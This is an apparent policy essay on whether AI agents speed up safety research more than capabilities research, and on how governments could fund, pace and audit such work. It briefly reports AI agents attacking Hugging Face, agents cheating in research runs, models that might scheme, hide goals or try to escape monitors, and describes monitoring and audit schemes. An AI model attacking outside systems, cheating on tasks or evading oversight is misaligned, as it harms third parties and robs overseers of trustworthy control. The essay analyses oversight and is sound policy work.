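Both companies measured themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to rate work done by AI is risky. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't see.

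The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that share of the work took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. In June, Anthropic said human code review had become its bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

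Public benchmarks have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the published results in one test in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. The paper acknowledges that such scores can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

One sign that AI labour is speeding up capabilities research would be models improving faster than they used to. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found conflicting evidence of this in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its recent Mythos models began a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch's result is what we would expect if chips were holding capabilities research back, which would be good news for safety.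 But Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until February, and a new model takes months to build, so any effect may not have shown up yet.

We can't tell from this evidence whether AI is speeding up safety or capabilities more, because Anthropic's published index doesn't separate the two. The closest we have to a direct comparison is how Anthropic divided its computing power during one week in July 2026. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part of that research.

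The higher figure for AI-driven research might mean that AI labour is more useful for safety, or only that the largest training runs, which use a huge amount of computing power for capabilities, don't count as AI-driven. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Neither figure is comparable with the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, because that was a share of all the computing power the company had secured.

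Still, the figures give a rough idea of scale. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If they were split between safety and other work in the same proportions as the computing power for AI-driven research, around 3,600 were working on safety. That is roughly six times the number of technical researchers worldwide who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. It would also leave more than seven agents on other work for every one on safety, so the estimate is encouraging only to someone who cares about the total amount of safety research rather than the ratio.

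Some safety work also has to grow to keep up with these agents. Anthropic says a monitor checked every one of their actions in advance, making more than a billion decisions in August, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Monitoring on this scale would be impossible without AI, but monitoring more agents doesn't necessarily help align the next model.

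Developers could answer the question much better by publishing the automation index separately for their safety and capabilities teams, along with each team's share of computing power. They could also randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without agents, and compare how long the projects take for each kind of research. For alignment, independent experts would also have to check the conclusions, because agents might finish quickly but get things wrong. If agents made capabilities projects five times as fast and alignment projects only twice as fast, a funder would know that more AI labour was leaving alignment further behind capabilities.

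Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements, but few rules require it. Fist and colleagues say that developers disclose the vast majority of this information voluntarily, if at all. They recommend that companies publish how they divide their computing power, though their example categories don't list safety research separately. They would keep this disclosure voluntary and limit legal requirements to information about how companies manage risk.

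### Pacing

If AI labour doesn't favour safety by itself, developers or governments can try to change the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, he wants coordinated slowdowns that would give safety measures more time.

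Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Evaluators wouldn't slow progress by themselves, but companies are more likely to keep an agreement if somebody can see when they break it. Anthropic had already argued in June that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead.

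A lead can still be valuable if a company uses it well. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its competitors and its agents think 15 times as fast as people. If it stopped work on capabilities and put all its agents on alignment, it would have up to seven and a half years of thinking time before anyone caught up. It would have much less if the agents often had to wait for human supervisors, and it could lose its lead at once if somebody stole the model.

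Fist and colleagues think "pacing" is too vague a term and suggest a more precise version. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff out of that research. It could use them to make further automation safer, through research on the models or on society's defences, or to spread existing AI by building new applications and giving customers more capacity.

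People can support this design without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects automation to change very little can accept a strict threshold, because they don't expect anyone to reach it. Even above the threshold, Fist and colleagues would allow progress much faster than today's. They mainly want to prevent models from gaining alarming new abilities every day or week.

How a company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities matters a great deal. Take the timing example again, with both kinds of research five times as fast as before and safety 3 years late. Suppose safety has 6% of the company's research computing power, as in Anthropic's sample week, and capabilities has the rest. If the company raises safety's share to 30%, safety gets five times as much computing power, while capabilities loses only about a quarter of its supply.

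| How research speed responds to computing power | Alignment takes | Dangerous capability takes | Safety arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields speed up or slow down in proportion | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | About 6 months early |
| Both change with the square root | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | About 8 months late |
| Capabilities changes in proportion, alignment not at all | 4 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years late |

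Safety starts with such a small share of the chips that moving more to it can greatly change the balance between safety and capabilities, but only if alignment researchers can use them. In the last row, the researchers are waiting for human judgement, so the company gains only the four months by which it slowed its own capabilities research. It would gain the same four months by giving the chips to its customers. Spreading existing AI may do people a lot of good, but it helps alignment only by delaying capabilities research.

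Enforcing any of this would be hard. A company told to move a quarter of its research chips to safety could relabel some of its existing projects, since plenty of research serves both safety and capabilities. An inspector could probably confirm that the company had cut back its largest training runs, but would find it much harder to tell whether the new safety projects were any good. The example also includes only one company. If a rival elsewhere kept going at full speed, the dangerous system would still arrive after a year.

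In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to prepare for pacing AI development by building technology to verify how companies use their chips, including a data centre designed so that outsiders can check what runs in it. They also suggest using the existing talks with China to work out guidelines and verification methods. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, particularly since governments might regulate badly. But they would rather create the option now and decide later whether to use it, because a government that waited until the danger was obvious might impose a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

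## Can a government buy this research and check it?

Governments already pay for some alignment research, and a few run institutes that test frontier models. Their record since 2025 gives some idea of how they would handle research done by AI agents.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with a little over £15 million to fund alignment research anywhere in the world. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and its first 60 grant recipients, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several philanthropic funders, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The recipients work in eight countries and get computing power and mentoring as well as money, according to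 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The institute received more than 800 applications and funded about one in thirteen. Many of the projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. This is some evidence that public money can widen the small pool of alignment researchers, though it's too early to say how good their work will be.

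Very little of what the institute has described is about automation. It gave details of three projects, and the one closest to automation is by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checking part to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. Such a system might one day make a trustworthy automated researcher. In the other two projects, economists at Yale and MIT study rules and incentives for AI systems, and researchers at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results.

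OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's assurance that the money would not influence how the institute selects projects. This is easy to believe for the first round, because OpenAI announced the gift only a day before the government announced the winners. Later rounds are a bigger worry, because the institute will want OpenAI and Anthropic to give again and to keep cooperating with its tests of their models. That gives it a reason to avoid funding research that would embarrass them, even if neither company asks it to.

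Conflicts of interest can come from advisers as well as from company money. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, which guides its research focus, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. The field is so small that a fund that turned away everyone connected to an adviser would lose some of the best applicants. It would do better to publish its conflict-of-interest rules and the reviewers' scores, so that outsiders could see whether it accepts projects with lower scores when they suit its backers.

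### Resolution's bet on theory

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have since left to try something larger. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and several colleagues founded Sequent with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a start-up was already using the name Sequent.

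Coefficient Giving then granted the new organisation $160 million, six weeks after their first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is certain and $52 million depends on the organisation's hiring and computing needs. The whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, so this one philanthropic grant was more than four times as large.

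The $108 million happens to match the largest grant in Hobbhahn's proposal, but that grant would pay to run a proven pipeline. Resolution is hiring first, aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and still has to work out how to automate their research. If that goes well, it hopes to raise at least ten times as much.

The founders are betting that theory will help them tell real progress from apparent progress. For example, they want to prove that training AI systems through debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training time and data. Nobody has proved this for neural networks. The founders plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. An idea from an AI agent would therefore have to pass a mathematical check as well as an experimental one.

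This could help a great deal. In the table's hypothetical example, agents produce 1,000 ideas, 50 of them good, and each check passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones.

| Checks | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passing ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Experiment and theory, with independent errors | 41 | 10 | 81% |
| Experiment and theory, when half the bad ideas that pass the experiment rest on an assumption built into both checks | 41 | 52 | 44% |

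The last row is another case of a shared flaw. A team that defines honesty badly can prove a theorem about the wrong property and then measure that same property in an experiment. Resolution's founders recognise this risk and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also admit that current models have worse research judgement than the best people, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time. Jacob Pfau, another founder from the institute, posted the warnings of Bowkis and colleagues on 14 May and the launch announcement less than four weeks later.

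A public funder should still find the approach attractive. A computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it, so reviewers could spend their time on the definitions and assumptions. These are usually much shorter than a thousand experimental reports, but they may not be easier to judge.

### The American budget

The British institute's US counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

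Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the agency at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and think managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the agency into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill before they lost their majority in January. That bill would give the agency $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The incoming Democratic majority has promised more oversight of AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was unclear what form this would take.

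| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Grants to outside researchers |
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Its own research, partly automated |
| CAISSI now | $10 million a year | Testing models |
| CAISSI under the proposal by Fist and colleagues | At least $84 million a year | Testing models, advising officials and companies, and contracts with developers |
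| CAISSI under the House bill | $100 million a year for three years | Testing models, writing standards and monitoring the industry |

Even the House bill would provide only $100 million a year, a thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify and a fiftieth of the $5 billion that the US government pledged for AI in science. Most of the American money would go on tests and advice, so a bigger CAISSI would not replace a research fund, though it might be able to check the research that such a fund had bought.

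### Paying for research that must be published

To pay for research, a government needs people who can choose good projects, and contracts that specify what the researchers must publish. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. A government has to run a fair competition and account for the money, so it will probably never match Coefficient Giving's six weeks.

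AI could make it much harder to choose which applications to fund. If two people each spend two hours on every one of 800 applications, the reviews take 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. If agents helped produce ten times as many applications, reviewing them the same way would take almost 20 years. The *TASTE* results suggest that models aren't yet good enough at judging proposals to take over this work.

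Governments can avoid some of this by giving a lot of money to one organisation. In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million, several times the size of the Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This needs far fewer reviewers, but it commits a lot of public money to one group's idea of safe AI. The Alignment Project spread its money over 60 ideas, so it can still succeed if most of them fail.

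Publication rules also need to change for automated research. With human researchers, it's usually enough to publish a paper and perhaps the data. An agent may try 150 methods and report the best, and readers can't tell how much of the result is luck unless they know about the other 149. A public funder should therefore ask for the full record of attempts, including those where an agent cheated. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a finding could be misused. A government could adopt the same rule but have someone outside the research team do the check, since a team might be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous.

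### Supplying computing power

Computing power is easier for a government to buy than good judgement, and several funders already supply it. The Alignment Project offers it along with its grants, and LawZero will use some of its public money to set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Companies also supply computing power, on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

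A modest public cluster would allow a lot of research on problems with a good score. Chen and colleagues' agents made roughly 150 half-hour training runs for each known failure, which add up to 75 chip-hours, not counting the tests. A cluster of 1,000 such chips could support about 320 of these searches a day, and would run out of well-characterised failures within days.

Even with free chips, an outside research team would still have to rent the best agents from a frontier developer or use weaker ones.

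Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISSI could also subsidise computing power for alignment teams inside the frontier developers. Those teams already have the expertise and can use the best models. But a company could respond by moving its own chips from alignment to capabilities. To check that it hadn't, the government would need to know how the company divided its computing power before the subsidy. Anthropic has published such figures for one week, but a contract would need figures for several months, from somebody other than the company.

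### Getting outside researchers access to frontier models

Resolution's founders expect some of the most capable models to stay out of general use long after they are developed. A company may refuse to share such a model with a small non-profit whose security is poor, or may be unable to share it if the government has a say in who gets access. Lack of access has already limited research. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on their open-ended questions.

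Governments have more bargaining power than a non-profit. The US government has a 30-day early access programme for new models, which Fist and colleagues describe as a way to find and patch software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Alignment researchers need something similar, but 30 days is rather short for them. For example, in the experiment where experts review 400 reports by agents and humans, each report takes two days to review. If the agents take six days to do the research, about 17 working days remain, and the review would need nearly 50 full-time experts.

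Security is the best reason for a government to get involved, because it's expensive and small teams can't easily share it. A government could run a secure site for approved researchers from many organisations to work on unreleased models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined foreign state without government help. Developers would also gain if the government offered that help in exchange for access.

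The terms of access matter as much as access itself. If a company can block publication or shut out a researcher after a critical paper, other researchers will notice and choose topics less likely to upset the company. Resolution stayed outside the frontier developers partly for this reason. Its founders wrote, "We might need to yell", meaning they may find only evidence that alignment is hard. An access agreement should let the company delay a paper for a fixed number of weeks to fix a security problem, but never block it.

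### Auditing developers' results

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to put controls on its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, and work with an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board receives the reports. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, and nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

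The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which could later become law. But even a strict auditor would check the company's controls and monitoring, not its alignment research. A monitor could catch every agent that tried to escape even if the company's safety assessment relied on ten tests with the same flaw.

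Outsiders have looked more deeply into at least one failure. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That funding gave it less need to please OpenAI. But philanthropy may become less independent of the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations, perhaps $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Auditors who depend on those donations would benefit indirectly from high share prices for AI companies.

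A state can pay auditors out of taxes, but it can also put political pressure on them. In April 2026 the director of the US AI testing agency lost the job within days of getting it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The agency also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August members of Congress started asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information.

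Working closely with the White House is a serious drawback for an agency acting as an auditor, because outsiders can't tell whether officials have toned down a finding. If the agency publishes nothing, outsiders also can't compare its findings with later events. Some people told the Associated Press that the close relationship could bring the agency more influence and money, which may be true when its role is to give advice.

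The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls itself and publishes the results. An agency could do something similar for the clearly defined parts of alignment research. It could use the code that Chen and colleagues released to repeat the search for all ten fixes for less than $10,000 in model fees, plus the cost of chips. It could then try each fix on models and tests that the developer hadn't used.

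Repeating the developer's work is less useful for an overall safety assessment, because an agency that uses the same agents and methods will probably make the same mistakes. The agency would learn more by starting from the question, such as whether the new model is scheming, and choosing its own methods before it reads the developer's answer. This takes more time and better staff, and most of an $84 million budget would be well spent on them.

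### A government project with its own checks

A government could avoid the problem of access by building the most capable AI itself. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to stop the project from training a new model or expanding an existing model's permissions. An internal audit team would examine how the project handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

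The plan for automated research includes the list of safety work to prepare in advance. It would also have the board set firm limits on what AI systems may do by themselves, and it would require oversight to increase as AI made the research faster.

The rule about oversight would be hard to follow. If agents made research five times as fast and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each result would get a fifth as much review. The project would have to hire many more reviewers, find much better tools for them, or slow the research down. Its leaders, under pressure to beat another country, might be tempted to decide that the existing reviewers could keep up.

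The developer and its auditors would also work for the same government. Legal powers would make the board harder to ignore than CAISSI, which can only advise. But a president who wanted a favourable assessment could still try to choose the board's members. An outside body, perhaps one that several countries ran together, would need to be able to repeat the most important tests.

### How to test a public auditor

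A public body could most directly show that it can tell sound automated research from unsound by scoring well on reports whose quality others already know. Sampura Research, a non-profit founded by former Google researchers, plans a similar test for the people and systems that judge AI. It has raised $6.5 million to build a "judge" that combines AI with human reviewers, and will rank it against AI judges and human reviewers working separately, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. A public auditor could take the same kind of test.

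Independent examiners would test the auditor by mixing sound and flawed reports, like those in the proposed experiment with planted errors, into its ordinary work without telling its staff which reports were tests. The auditor would also have to approve most of the sound reports, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The number of flawed reports in the test determines how much a good score proves. If the auditor catches all of 60, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such flaws. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300. A test with 60 flawed and 60 sound reports would cost about $360,000 in model fees, at $3,000 a report, and take 240 days of reviewers' time. Even CAISSI could afford this on its present budget.

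The examiners should give the same reports to the public body, a cheap AI reviewer and the developer's own staff, because the public body's score would mean little without a comparison. If the AI reviewer caught as many flaws as the public body, the government could save its money. If the developer's staff caught more, they would be the better reviewers, although they have a stronger motive to keep quiet about what they find. To justify its funding, the public body has to catch flaws that both of them miss.

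No examiner knows whether a new frontier model is scheming, and a model that developed a goal by itself might hide it differently from one trained to hide a goal. The auditor could add to the evidence of its competence by publishing predictions about real research. For example, before Anthropic tried a training method that its agents had developed on Claude Sonnet 4, an auditor could have read the earlier results and predicted whether the improvement would carry over. The improvement did not clearly carry over. An auditor that made 50 such predictions a year and was usually right would have shown that it could recognise weak research before the results were known.

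The auditor must also be able to publish an unwelcome result. A government could make this easier by giving the agency's director a fixed term and requiring the agency to release its test scores and audit reports by a set date, unless a court agreed to keep them secret. The real test would be whether a report still came out on time after the agency told a major developer that its safety assessment was unsound and the developer complained to the government.
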